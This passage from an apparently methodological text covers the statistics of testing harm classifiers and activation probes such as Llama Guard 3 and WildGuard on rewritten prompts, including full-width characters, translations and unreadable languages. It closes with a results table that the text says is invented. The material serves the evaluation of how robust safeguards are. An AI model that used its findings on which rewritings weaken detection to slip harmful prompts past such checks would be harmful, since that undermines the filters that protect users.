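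Zhang and colleagues reported one condition as unmeasured, Llama Guard 3 on prompts in full-width characters. Its score was 0.001 below its floor of 0.707, a gap far smaller than its range across splits, 0.63 to 0.79. Another condition, on WildGuard, scored 0.004 above its floor, and its range also included the floor. They counted that condition as passing but not as established, and a separate control later excluded it. Calling both conditions unmeasured would have been more consistent, since neither score was distinguishable from its floor.

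The floor also depends on the multiplier, which here is two standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues checked how far they could change it without changing any verdict. The range was 1.58 to 2.12 for WildGuard and 2.11 to 3.44 for Llama Guard 3, so 2 was slightly too low for Llama Guard 3. At that value, one of the rewritings that the base model could not read would have exceeded the floor. Reporting this range lets readers see which results depend on the multiplier.

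A clearer rule is to resample items to compute an interval for the score minus the floor, and to call the condition unmeasured unless the whole interval is above zero. The experimenter should fix this rule before seeing the scores. Kirin uses the related label "unresolved" for any comparison whose 95% interval is too wide to show an effect or rule one out. For example, adding activations to a baseline that included question difficulty raised the AUROC by 0.032 on 599 questions, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

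### A model results table

The results below are invented. The experimenter translated the 200 prompts into French and into a language in which the model is less proficient. Each of the five folds has 160 training prompts, and nested selection on English scores sets the layer and penalty. The floor comes from ten languages the model cannot read. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals from 2,000 resamples of whole prompts.

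| Result | French | Less familiar language |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext baseline | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.95) | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.95) |
| Unseen-item score | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.89) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) |
| Control floor | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Unseen-item score minus floor | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) |
| Loss from translation | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | unmeasured |
| Share of signal retained | 80% | unmeasured |
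| Score on seen items | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0.65 (0.57 to 0.73) |
| Item memory | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.18) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) |
| Text-only baseline, English originals | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.81) | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.81) |
| Unseen-item score minus text-only baseline | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | unmeasured |

In French, the probe separates harmful from benign prompts it has never seen, scoring 0.08 lower than in English. Testing only prompts the probe had already seen would have given 0.96, which is above the plaintext baseline and might have suggested that translation makes harm easier to detect. The probe also does better than word counts on the English originals, but its advantage could be slight because the lower end of that interval is 0.02. In the less familiar language, the score is too close to the floor to show whether the model doesn't represent harm in those prompts or represents it in a way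 the English probe cannot detect.
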